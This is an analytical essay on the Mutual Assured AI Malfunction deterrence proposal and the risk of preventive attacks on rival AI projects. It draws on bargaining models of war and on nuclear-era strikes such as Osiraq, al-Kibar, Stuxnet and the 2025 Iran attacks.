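Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. For the threat to work, a state must recognise a dangerous project in time and leave harmless ones alone. Arnold, a political scientist who criticises the proposal, thinks the United States and China will often fail at both. A state that misses real progress could let its rival win, and one that mistakes ordinary activity for a bid for dominance could start a needless conflict. In his example of the second error, China buys chips for a national cloud service and Washington takes the purchases for a superintelligence project.

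A state might fail to recognise that a rival is close, for several reasons. Tracking the rival's chips and data centres would miss advances in algorithms, as DeepSeek showed. Progress may come in bursts that are over before an intelligence agency has confirmed them. The work is also spread across many laboratories, at least a dozen in the United States alone. And states may lie about their progress, especially if they expect the truth to provoke sabotage.

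Espionage could fill some of the gaps, but a spy who measures a rival's progress can also steal its methods, and a government that catches one has no good way to tell which he came to do. Arnold thinks spying is currently easier for China, because security at Western laboratories is lax and the Chinese state can watch its own laboratories more closely.

A state might also attack early because it expects to be attacked. If two rivals each expect to be attacked once they look close to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack first, even on weak evidence.

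The false-alarm example shows how poor observation weakens the threat of sabotage. Suppose a state always sabotages its rival when the indicator gives an alarm. The rival then faces an 80% chance of sabotage if it gets close and a 20% chance if it holds back, so holding back lowers the risk by 60 percentage points. If secrecy and deception made the indicator less accurate, changing those chances to 50% and 40%, holding back would lower the risk by only 10 points. The rival might well decide to go ahead, even if it fully believed the threat.

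In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that any race to superintelligence would have these problems. States would spy on one another, misread the evidence and consider attacks whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. They say their proposal would reduce the danger because it includes regular communication, clearer warnings and, eventually, ways for each side to check the other's data centres.

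Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM didn't create the danger, but MAIM can still fail to deter, so their reply doesn't refute Arnold's main point. Much depends on whether states would become more open. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments won't accept checks without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would supply one. But the same threat would also give a government a strong reason to hide its most important work.

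### Where to draw a red line

A red line is a development that a state says or implies will trigger its response. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be too vague to serve as one. Their main candidate is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. They say sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation by themselves.

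This line has the advantage of marking a step that could lead directly to superintelligence. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, objects that a recursion might last only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. Their answer fits the estimates for full automation better, but a state would spend part of that time finding out that the recursion had begun. In Bostrom's worked example, the last hundredfold gain takes about ten weeks, so a government that needed three months to confirm that the final stage had begun would be too late.

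A bigger difficulty is that automation is gradual. If Anthropic's figure for autonomous research rose from 26% to 40%, then 60%, then 90%, no single increase would look like a good reason to start a conflict. Each increase that a rival tolerated would also make its next warning less believable. A developer could even have a person approve every experiment without reading it, and claim that AI was only assisting.

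Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have said that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a grid failure, while research automation could pass any given level without a visible event. A vague threshold would therefore leave both sides arguing about how far automation had progressed as well as where the threshold was.

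A limit on computing power would be easier to state and, at least for large sites, easier to observe. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed treaties that would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations. The limits range from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold difference, so there is little agreement about where the danger begins.

The limit would also have to keep falling, because better algorithms let a developer get the same result from less computing power. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a result that took 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. To keep preventing that result, a government would eventually have to look for sites too small to find. A developer might also stay below the limit by improving an existing model in many small steps. One of the four proposals tries to prevent this with a separate, lower limit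 on work after the main training run.

### Graded levels instead of a single line

Liu Chong has proposed replacing fixed red lines with graded levels of risk and response. He works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. He also writes on nuclear weapons, the subject of Sinification's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*.

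Graded responses suit the evidence better than a single fixed line because a government can adjust them as its confidence changes. After one alarm, at 31% confidence, it might ask the rival for an explanation and assign more analysts. After two independent alarms, at 64%, it might demand access to a site or prepare sanctions. It wouldn't have to choose between doing nothing and attacking a project that was probably harmless. MAIM also includes graded responses, with rivals starting with milder measures to show their concern. But its supporters still tie the threat of severe sabotage to a particular kind of research, whereas Liu would move away from fixed lines altogether.

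If evidence is graded by level, a state could still advance to just below each boundary. The two governments might also grade the same evidence differently. The United States, for example, might treat automated research at a Chinese company as a serious risk and the same work at an American company as normal business. If each government graded the other on its own private scale, a response that one considered mild could look to the other like the start of an attack.

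Agreeing on a shared scale would be hard. After their summit in September 2026, the United States and China planned a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents, which is a much narrower task. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to require notification. Tracking a gradual rise in automated research would be harder, because the governments would have to exchange figures regularly and not only after an incident.

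## Why a state might attack to stop a rival, and when it would not

A government has to decide whether to use force if warnings and sanctions fail, or if it thinks it has no time for them. In a pre-emptive attack, a state strikes because it believes its enemy is about to strike. In a preventive attack, a state strikes a rival that may have no plans to attack anyone, because the state expects the balance of power to turn against it and would rather fight now than later.

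China would be making a preventive attack if it bombed American data centres because it expected AI to make the United States dominant within three years. If American forces saw the bombers preparing to take off and destroyed them on the ground, their attack would be pre-emptive. Fear of a preventive attack can therefore lead a state to make a pre-emptive one. Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that pre-emptive war may be legal, while purely preventive war usually isn't.

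Mueller considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to an AGI race, but data centres can also become targets in wars fought for other reasons. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. In a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces.

### Why a peaceful deal might fail

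War damages both sides, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon explored why states sometimes fail to reach one in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, such as control of a region and its trade. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the damage from fighting would be equivalent to losing 0.1 a year for each, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year to each, while splitting the stake evenly would give each 0.5.

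The settlement becomes fragile if one state is about to grow much stronger. The leading state can promise to keep sharing the stake evenly, and may mean it, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is stronger. Because of this commitment problem, the lagging state may fight today, even though both sides would be better off if the promise were binding. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war that scholars had explained separately.

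The lagging state attacks if:

Value of fighting now > most the leader can give now + discounted value of what the lagging state can expect later

A deal to avoid war is difficult because the leading state controls what it gives its rival today but can't guarantee what it will give once it no longer fears a war.

### A worked example

The stake is still 1 a year and the war cost is still 0.1 a year, and we assume that whoever wins a war keeps the whole stake for good. Both governments have a discount factor of 0.9, meaning they value a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit now. While the lagging state still has an even chance of winning, war gives it an expected 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year for ever, which is worth 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4 today.

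Now suppose the lagging state's chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.05 by next year. Fighting next year would be worth 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 a year, so the lagging state would give up the whole stake rather than fight, and the leader would have no need to give it anything. The best peace the lagging state can get now is the entire stake this year and nothing afterwards, which is worth 1. War now is worth 4, so it attacks. As a steady annual income, war is worth 0.4 and peace at most 0.1.

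The leader doesn't want this war either, because it also gets only 0.4 a year from fighting. It would give up more than 1 to avoid war, but it can't hand over more than the whole stake in a single year. Only a higher cost of war would stop the attack. At 0.4 a year, war is worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 to the lagging state, the same as the best peace, and at any higher cost that state accepts its decline.

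The result changes if the same fall takes ten years, at 4.5 percentage points a year. After one year, the lagging state's chance of winning is still 0.455, so war is still worth 0.355 a year, or 3.55 in total. Because the threat of war remains credible, the leader has to keep making concessions. To prevent an attack in the first year, it must give up 4 − 0.9 × 3.55 = 0.805, about four-fifths of the stake. The concession shrinks a little each year, to 0.4 in the ninth, and then stops. The leader gets the equivalent of 0.6 a year, compared with 0.4 from war.

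The table gives the payment the leader would have to make in the first year, depending on how long the fall takes.

| Length of the fall | Share of the stake needed in the first year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.00 | Attack |
| 3 years | 1.75 | Attack |
| 6 years | 1.08 | Attack |
| 7 years | 0.98 | Peace |
| 10 years | 0.81 | Peace |
| 20 years | 0.60 | Peace |

With these numbers, the leader can prevent an attack by making concessions only if the shift in power takes at least about seven years. If both governments were more patient and valued next year at 95% of this year, the shift would have to take at least fifteen years, because a government that cares more about the future loses more from a permanent decline.

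### How far the example applies to AI

A moderate takeoff may fall outside the dangerous range even though it lasts only months or years, because the example is about military power, which may change more slowly than AI does. Mueller assumes that major economies and militaries would need more than a few years to absorb AGI after it arrived. If that took ten years, even a six-month takeoff might leave the leader enough time to make the concessions needed to keep the peace.

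A long takeoff isn't safe if most of the change comes at the end, as it does in Bostrom's example of accelerating growth. Suppose the lagging state's chance of winning stays at 0.5 for nine years and then collapses in the tenth. The leader can keep the peace with small concessions for nine years, but just before the collapse it faces the same problem as in the one-year case.

The example also assumes that the lagging state will agree to end up with nothing after ten years in exchange for concessions from the leader at the start. A government might give up influence over a disputed sea on those terms, but it is hard to imagine one giving up its independence. The leader would also need something valuable enough to offer, and its own voters or officials would have to accept a large concession to a country that was becoming weaker. These difficulties make a peaceful deal harder to reach than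 the table suggests.

The example makes war look more attractive than it probably is, because it relies on three other uncertain assumptions: that a war would settle the dispute permanently, that the leader would take everything it could, and that the lagging state knows when its power will collapse.

### What would make an attack more likely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, analyse the decision through a set of variables instead of a single equation. They are researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, quotes their four variables:

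- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how effective the available preventive strategies would be
- how much those strategies would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms. An earlier version of the study reached the same conclusion from three scenarios of how the pressure to attack could develop. War is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. The conclusion is less reassuring about sabotage or cyberattacks that stop short of war. Hendrycks and his co-authors, who propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), think preventive action is much more likely.

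The beliefs that Burdette and Demelash identify all concern the first variable, the shift in power, and the worked example helps explain why they matter. Explosive growth and decisive weapons would make the lagging state's chance of winning fall further, rapid change would leave less time for payments, and a lasting lead would remove any hope of recovery. Suppose the lagging state expected its chance of winning to collapse for one year and then return to 0.5, and didn't expect the leader to attack it in the meantime. The leader could keep the peace by giving up about three-quarters of the stake now. If the lagging state expected the collapse to last two years, even the whole stake would not quite be enough.

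The last variable, the apparent inevitability of conflict, depends on what a government thinks its rival would do with greater power. Burdette and Demelash count both war and overreaching by the rival as conflict. In the example, the leader leaves the lagging state nothing after the shift. If the lagging state expected to keep at least a third of the stake, peace would be worth at least 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4 a year, and it would have no reason to attack. The leader therefore doesn't have to promise equality, but it does have to make a promise of one-third believable, and every remedy for the commitment problem has to overcome that difficulty.

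Import AI concludes from the study that politicians who believe AI will transform the world have a stronger reason to attack a rival's project. This is awkward for people who hold that belief themselves, since they usually want politicians to share it. Keeping politicians ignorant would be a poor solution, because they could find out suddenly in a crisis, when they would have much less time to think.

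### Whether an attack would work

Mueller writes that an attacker could target laboratories, chip factories, data centres or power stations. It could also corrupt the AI models, or threaten and kill the people who build or finance them. Its methods could range from long-range missiles to a cyberattack that nobody noticed for months. States have used or considered nearly all of these methods against nuclear programmes and conventional weapons.

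Having many possible targets helps the attacker, because a defender that protects its data centres may leave its power supply exposed. But it also means destroying one target may not achieve much. If missiles hit a large data centre, the company using it would still have its researchers and methods, and probably copies of its models elsewhere. It could move its most important work to other sites. Destroying a unique factory would do more lasting damage, but would also hurt countries and companies that had no part in the dispute.

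An attack on an AI project would therefore be more likely to delay the rival than to win the permanent victory in the worked example. Suppose the lagging state receives half the stake now and expects to receive nothing from next year. A strike that delays its decline by two years is worth 0.45 + 0.405 today, or about 0.86 of a year's stake. If the strike has only a 50% chance of success, the expected gain is 0.43. In the example's full war, the lagging state loses 0.1 a year for ever, which is worth 1 today, so a war of that size wouldn't be worth starting just to gain two years. Sabotage might still be worthwhile if the state lost very little by it.

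Delaying the leader is worth more if the lagging state can use the time to catch up. If it can't, it will face the same decision again once the leader has rebuilt, and by then the leader will probably have better defences and a grievance over the attack.

The leading state can reduce what a rival would expect to gain from an attack. Mueller suggests concealing important sites, shooting down incoming weapons, strengthening cybersecurity, and spreading the work so that no single loss is crippling. These measures cost money and can slow the state's own progress, so they appeal least to a government that thinks it is in a close race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) nevertheless recommend that the United States put resilience and avoiding strategic disaster first. Their strategy does not try to win the race or restrict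 it.

Mueller points out that if a government would lose little by attacking, it has little reason to hold back, even when the chance of success is tiny. An army can't invade a country without risking heavy losses, but a small group of hackers can attempt a break-in every week. Good defences should therefore do more to discourage missile strikes than cyberattacks.

### What an attack would cost

The best reason to expect restraint between the United States, China and Russia is the danger of nuclear war. In the worked example, the lagging state gets 4 from attacking and at most 1 from peace, a difference of 3. Suppose nuclear war would reduce its payoff by a further 30, three times the loss from giving up the whole stake forever. If an attack carried more than a 10% risk of nuclear war, the lagging state would do better to accept its decline.

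Nuclear weapons also reduce the motive to attack. If Fearon is right that a superintelligent rival still couldn't safely invade a nuclear power, the lagging state's position would never become as hopeless as the example assumes. The state could lose a great deal of influence and still protect its territory and government. He concludes that governments have much less reason to take extreme measures out of fear that another state will get AGI first.

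This reassurance disappears if a government thinks AI is about to make its nuclear weapons useless. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributes to the same collection, warns that such a government may feel it has to strike while it still can. Its nuclear weapons would still give it some protection during the attack, because the state leading in AI would also have to fear escalation.

Fearon doubts that leaders would calmly plan a nuclear first strike just because AI had improved their chances of success. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. A war that began this way would be pre-emptive, and it could happen even if neither government had ever wanted a preventive war.

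The threat of retaliation is less convincing against limited attacks. Mueller thinks it would take more than a few small strikes to cripple American AI, and that US nuclear and conventional forces may do much to deter a larger attack. But nobody expects a nuclear response to a corrupted training run. Some level of damage between these two would provoke massive retaliation, and neither side knows exactly what it is.

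A threat to respond in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race. Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who gives up a rook to capture the opponent's queen. If China disabled the leading American project and the United States then disabled a weaker Chinese one, China might consider the exchange a success. To deter China, the United States would have to threaten something China valued more than its AI, and China might doubt that the United States would escalate that far.

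To retaliate, the victim also has to know who attacked it. It would quickly identify the source of a missile attack, but hackers can disguise their work, and a fire at a substation could be sabotage or an accident. A hidden attack is therefore less risky for the attacker, and is probably what nuclear deterrence is least able to prevent. But an attacker may be unable to do enough damage to stop a large national programme without revealing itself.

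### Acting without knowing how close the rival is

The lagging state in the worked example is certain that it will decline, but a real government would have to act on a probability. Suppose the state thinks that its position will collapse next year with probability *q*, and that otherwise nothing will change. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 3.6 × (1 − *q*), since keeping its present position would be worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. War is still worth 4, so the state attacks if *q* is above one-sixth, or about 17%.

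This threshold is disturbingly low. With the warning indicator described earlier, an alarm raised the probability that a rival was close from 10% to 31%. The leader could prevent an attack by giving up about three-quarters of the stake before the alarm, but not afterwards. The lagging state would then attack despite a 69% chance that its rival wasn't close.

Uncertainty does discourage the state from fighting a high-cost war, but it discourages a low-cost attack much less reliably. When the state was sure of its decline, it would fight at any war cost below 0.4 a year, but when the chance of decline was 31%, it would fight only if the cost was below about 0.23. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation, similarly concludes that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to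 attack especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is.

A state may also doubt that it will see the next breakthrough coming. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, surprised the United States in 1957. A government that fears another surprise may decide that waiting for better evidence is too dangerous.

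Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. She argues that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable because states would form consistent expectations sooner. The payment table suggests the opposite, since the leader can buy peace only if power shifts slowly. If governments can follow each other's progress, a slow shift gives them time to bargain. If they can't, it also gives them more years in which to misread an alarm. Greater transparency would help in either case, but the argument for greater speed is weak because a fast shift would leave the commitment problem unsolved even if both sides saw it coming.

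### Why the leader might be the attacker

Burdette and Demelash find that a preventive attack is more likely to come from a state that already has AGI and wants to preserve its monopoly than from a lagging state trying to stop the leader. Most discussion of preventive attack concerns the lagging state.

The same equation gives one possible explanation. Suppose the leader has already pulled ahead and has a 95% chance of winning a war, but its rival will restore an even balance next year. At a war cost of 0.1 a year, fighting now is worth 0.85 a year to the leader, while the best peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. Because the leader is so much more likely to win, it would choose war at any cost below 0.85 a year, more than twice the 0.4 that a lagging state with an even chance of victory would tolerate.

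A state with AGI would also know more about what the technology could do, because it could see the results in its own economy and armed forces. A lagging state has to decide whether AGI would be decisive before anyone has built it. The leader might also use its AI to find the rival's projects and attack them more precisely. If AGI had brought smaller gains than it expected, however, it would have less reason to protect its monopoly.

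Even if the lagging state decides not to attack, the leader may later attack it for trying to catch up. Nuclear-armed rivals would still have some protection, because a 95% chance of winning is worth little to the leader if the war destroys several of its cities. A smaller country with a promising AI project and no nuclear weapons would be in much greater danger.

### What a losing state could do instead

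The RAND paper classifies the strategic responses open to a state whose rival seems about to win the AGI race, and focuses mostly on preventive action against the rival's AI development. It also considers a state that has already won and faces a challenge to its new position. A government deciding whether to attack needs to compare attacking with the best of its other options, some of which may be better than they appear in the worked example.

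Many countries could do little except accept the outcome and perhaps try to influence how the leader used its AI. A major power would have more options. Mueller suggests that China might let the United States reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and then try to apply them more effectively. An attack would destroy or delay the work that China hoped to copy, so Beijing would probably prioritize espionage. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use a private company's AGI.

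China may care less about AGI than the example implies. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. Stokes also doubts that building AGI would automatically make either country dominant. A government that shares this view has more reason to wait rather than attack.

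The United States currently leads, but some American analysts are considering what it should do if China overtakes it. Stokes recommends that Washington hold an exercise to work out when and how it might act against a Chinese AGI project. He also recommends preparing to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. According to a South China Morning Post article reproduced in *Quick Luddite Notes*, he wants American agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres.

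The AI-generated summary in OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) presents Stokes's recommendations as a proposal for strikes and says that many people have criticised it as reckless. The published recommendations are more cautious, since an exercise could lead officials to conclude that strikes would be a mistake. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, objects to attacking data centres over how China might use them in future, and warns that such strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. Chinese officials can also read the proposal, and it may give them a reason to hide or disperse their most important work even if Washington never adopts it.

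## What states did when a rival neared the atomic bomb

No government has used force to keep a rival from building superintelligence. The closest evidence comes from the atomic bomb, which several states feared would let an enemy threaten their survival. They considered attacks much more often than they carried them out. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, which predates the 2025 strikes on Iran, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars that had begun for other reasons.

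### The Soviet and Chinese bombs

Between 1945 and 1949, the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and knew that the Soviet Union wanted its own. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote soon after the war that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. President Truman's government instead tried to negotiate international control, and kept building bombs when that failed.

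A preventive war against the Soviet Union was unlikely to succeed. In mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 bombs, and its planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe even if American bombers used them all. American officials also did not expect a Soviet bomb until about 1953. Calls for preventive war grew after the Soviet test of August 1949, but Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly ruled it out in June 1950. By then Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

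Washington had much better warning about China. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), American officials knew of Mao's programme by 1959 and expected a first test in 1963 or 1964. The test took place in October 1964.

The National Security Archive (2001), which collects declassified documents, reports that President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear sites or sending in paramilitary teams, and that American officials talked with Taiwan about military action. According to Fuhrmann, the options included tactical nuclear weapons. In June 1963 William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a White House meeting that the United States and the Soviet Union together could handle the Chinese, even if it took an "accidental drop" on their facilities. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic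 Energy Commission, described the meeting in his diary, which is the subject of the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

U.S. officials disagreed about how dangerous a Chinese bomb would be. One Pentagon office warned that any serious conflict with a nuclear China could mean 100 million deaths, according to The Irish Times' *Military action to curb China's power debated*. The State Department was calmer, and judged in a major study of October 1963, which the National Security Archive also describes, that a Chinese bomb would be militarily useful for deterring attacks on China's territory.

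President Johnson's advisers were still considering a strike on China's nuclear program in 1964. "I'm for this," McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, wrote on one memo. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that American officials asked whether the Soviet Union would cooperate, but the Soviets weren't interested. That September, Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack.

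The historian John Newhouse, quoted by the National Security Archive, judged in 1988 that the alarmists had been wrong about the scale of China's programme, its political effect and its aggressive purpose. China has since built hundreds of warheads, so his judgement on scale looks weaker today, but the build-up took decades. American intelligence predicted the date of China's first test quite accurately, but the officials who wanted to attack were mistaken about what China would do with the bomb.

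The Soviet Union came closer to attacking China in 1969, when China already had the bomb. During border fighting that year, it seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities. The United States made its disapproval known, China agreed to talks, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

### Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria

In the 1970s Iraq bought the Osiraq research reactor from France. Saddam Hussein publicly described the purchase as the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. In April 1979 Israeli agents damaged the reactor cores in a French factory before they could be shipped. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the main reactor, which had not yet started running.

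Governments disagreed widely about how dangerous Iraq's Osiraq reactor was. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter (2005) reports that Israel thought the reactor could make about 8 kg of plutonium a year, while France estimated 4 kg, Iraq 2 kg and the CIA roughly 1 kg. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg, so Iraq would have had to run the reactor for between eight months and five years, depending on the estimate. Part of the disagreement was about how Iraq would make the plutonium. The CIA thought that surrounding the core with uranium could raise output to 10 kg a year, but that Iraq would struggle to do this without the French technicians or international inspectors noticing.

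Former Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Barak estimated that the attack delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years. Reiter doubts that it caused a substantial delay. After the raid, Saddam brought his leading nuclear physicist back from detention and told him to build a bomb in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. By 1990, the physicist expected Iraq to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

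Jeremy Tamsett, who defends Israel's raid on Iraq's reactor, argues that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved very difficult, and that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that inspectors would have blocked the plutonium route anyway. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done without the raid, but Israel destroyed a reactor that foreigners could monitor, and Iraq responded with a much larger secret programme.

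The attack on Syria turned out better for Israel. In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused because, he later wrote in his memoirs, attacking a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Israel destroyed the reactor itself that September, before it began operating.

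Syria bulldozed the remains of the reactor and did not retaliate, and few leaders condemned the attack. Israel did not publicly admit responsibility for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president to do nothing. The United States, Israel's ally, had decided against bombing the same reactor. Fuhrmann argues that allies can differ in this way because a rival's bomb looks more threatening to a state that has already fought that rival, and Israel had fought several wars against Syria.

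### Sabotage and war against Iran

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant break down by changing their speed, and hid the cause by showing operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Outside estimates of how long the worm delayed Iran's nuclear program range from almost no time to about two years, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Iran didn't respond with open military force, although American officials later blamed it for cyberattacks on US banks.

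The attacks of 2025 were much larger. On 13 June Israel began bombing nuclear sites and killing Iranian scientists and generals. American bombers joined on 22 June, hitting Natanz, a site near Isfahan and the underground plant at Fordow. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main nuclear sites. A Reuters report of 22 June called them a test of the widely held view that attacks can delay a nuclear programme but can't stop a country determined to build the bomb. American estimates of the delay soon ranged from a few months to two years. Inspectors lost track of about 440 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched most of the way to weapons grade.

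Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed the next day and lasted about eight months. In early 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, as AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026) reports. The 2025 strikes may have delayed an Iranian bomb, but they didn't end the confrontation.

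### Which programmes states attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked for patterns in a new data set covering 1941 to 2000. It includes every case they identified in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They found three main predictors:

- the two states had already fought each other
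- the state with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic
- the two states had divergent foreign policy interests

The estimated effect of past fighting is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code on the original data and got the same figure. This confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases correctly.

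Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that fear of retaliation did not deter states, and that concern about international condemnation seemed to make no difference. Individual cases suggest that both sometimes mattered. Fuhrmann writes that the United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences. India called off an attack on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it expected other countries to condemn it.

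These effects may not show up in the data set because it covers plans as well as attacks. A government that prepares a strike and then cancels it still counts as having seriously considered one. Fear of retaliation could therefore do little to deter planning but a great deal to deter attacks. Too few attacks have occurred outside wartime to settle the question. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria.

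In that article they thought an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. This was no longer a good reason for doubt when the attack came in June 2025, because the two countries had bombed each other in 2024. The attack therefore fits the pattern they had found, even though their forecast looks wrong in hindsight.

### How much time the attacks bought

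An attack delays a programme for longer if the attacker can find everything important and the victim can't easily replace it. In November 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme, and set production back by a few months. In 1991, American bombers left parts of Iraq's programme untouched because the United States didn't know where those parts were, or even that they existed.

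Osiraq in Iraq and al-Kibar in Syria were easier targets than Iran's nuclear sites because each was the main site of its country's programme. Both countries also depended on foreign help, and France declined to rebuild Osiraq. Iran had more sites and enough engineers to rebuild them, so Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted in 2012 that an attack would achieve much.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer similarly suggests in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) that an attack may persuade a state with a rudimentary programme to give up, because rebuilding would cost too much. A state that has already mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and the attack gives it another reason to want the bomb. A strike is therefore most likely to work early, when there is least evidence that the programme is dangerous.

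The United States and China resemble Iran more than the Iraq of 1981, because they have many data centres and AI researchers. But China has more trouble getting advanced chips, so losing a large data centre might set China back more than it would the United States.

### The Cuban missile crisis

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their enemies attacked them, so the Cuban missile crisis is better evidence of what one nuclear power might risk to stop another from improving its position.

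In October 1962, American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. The missiles would have let the Soviet Union hit far more of the United States, but the Americans still had several times as many nuclear weapons. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told President Kennedy's advisers that he didn't think the missiles changed the strategic balance at all, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought they changed it substantially. Kennedy said afterwards that the missiles would have appeared to change the balance of power, and that appearances contribute to reality.

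Kennedy considered an air strike and an invasion but chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and one in two. In the earlier worked example, a state facing permanent decline was better off not attacking if the risk of nuclear war exceeded 10%. Kennedy seems to have accepted a greater risk over a much smaller shift in power, even allowing for the chance that a war would have stayed conventional.

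The danger was also greater than he knew. Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons that American intelligence hadn't detected. Fidel Castro's letter to Khrushchev of 26 October, listed in Temple University's collection of documents on the crisis, urged him to attack the United States if the Americans invaded.

Khrushchev agreed to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. American aircraft could photograph the Soviet missiles as they left. An agreement to give up an advance in AI would be harder to check, because a government could hand over one copy of a model and keep another.

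### Attacks on data centres in 2026

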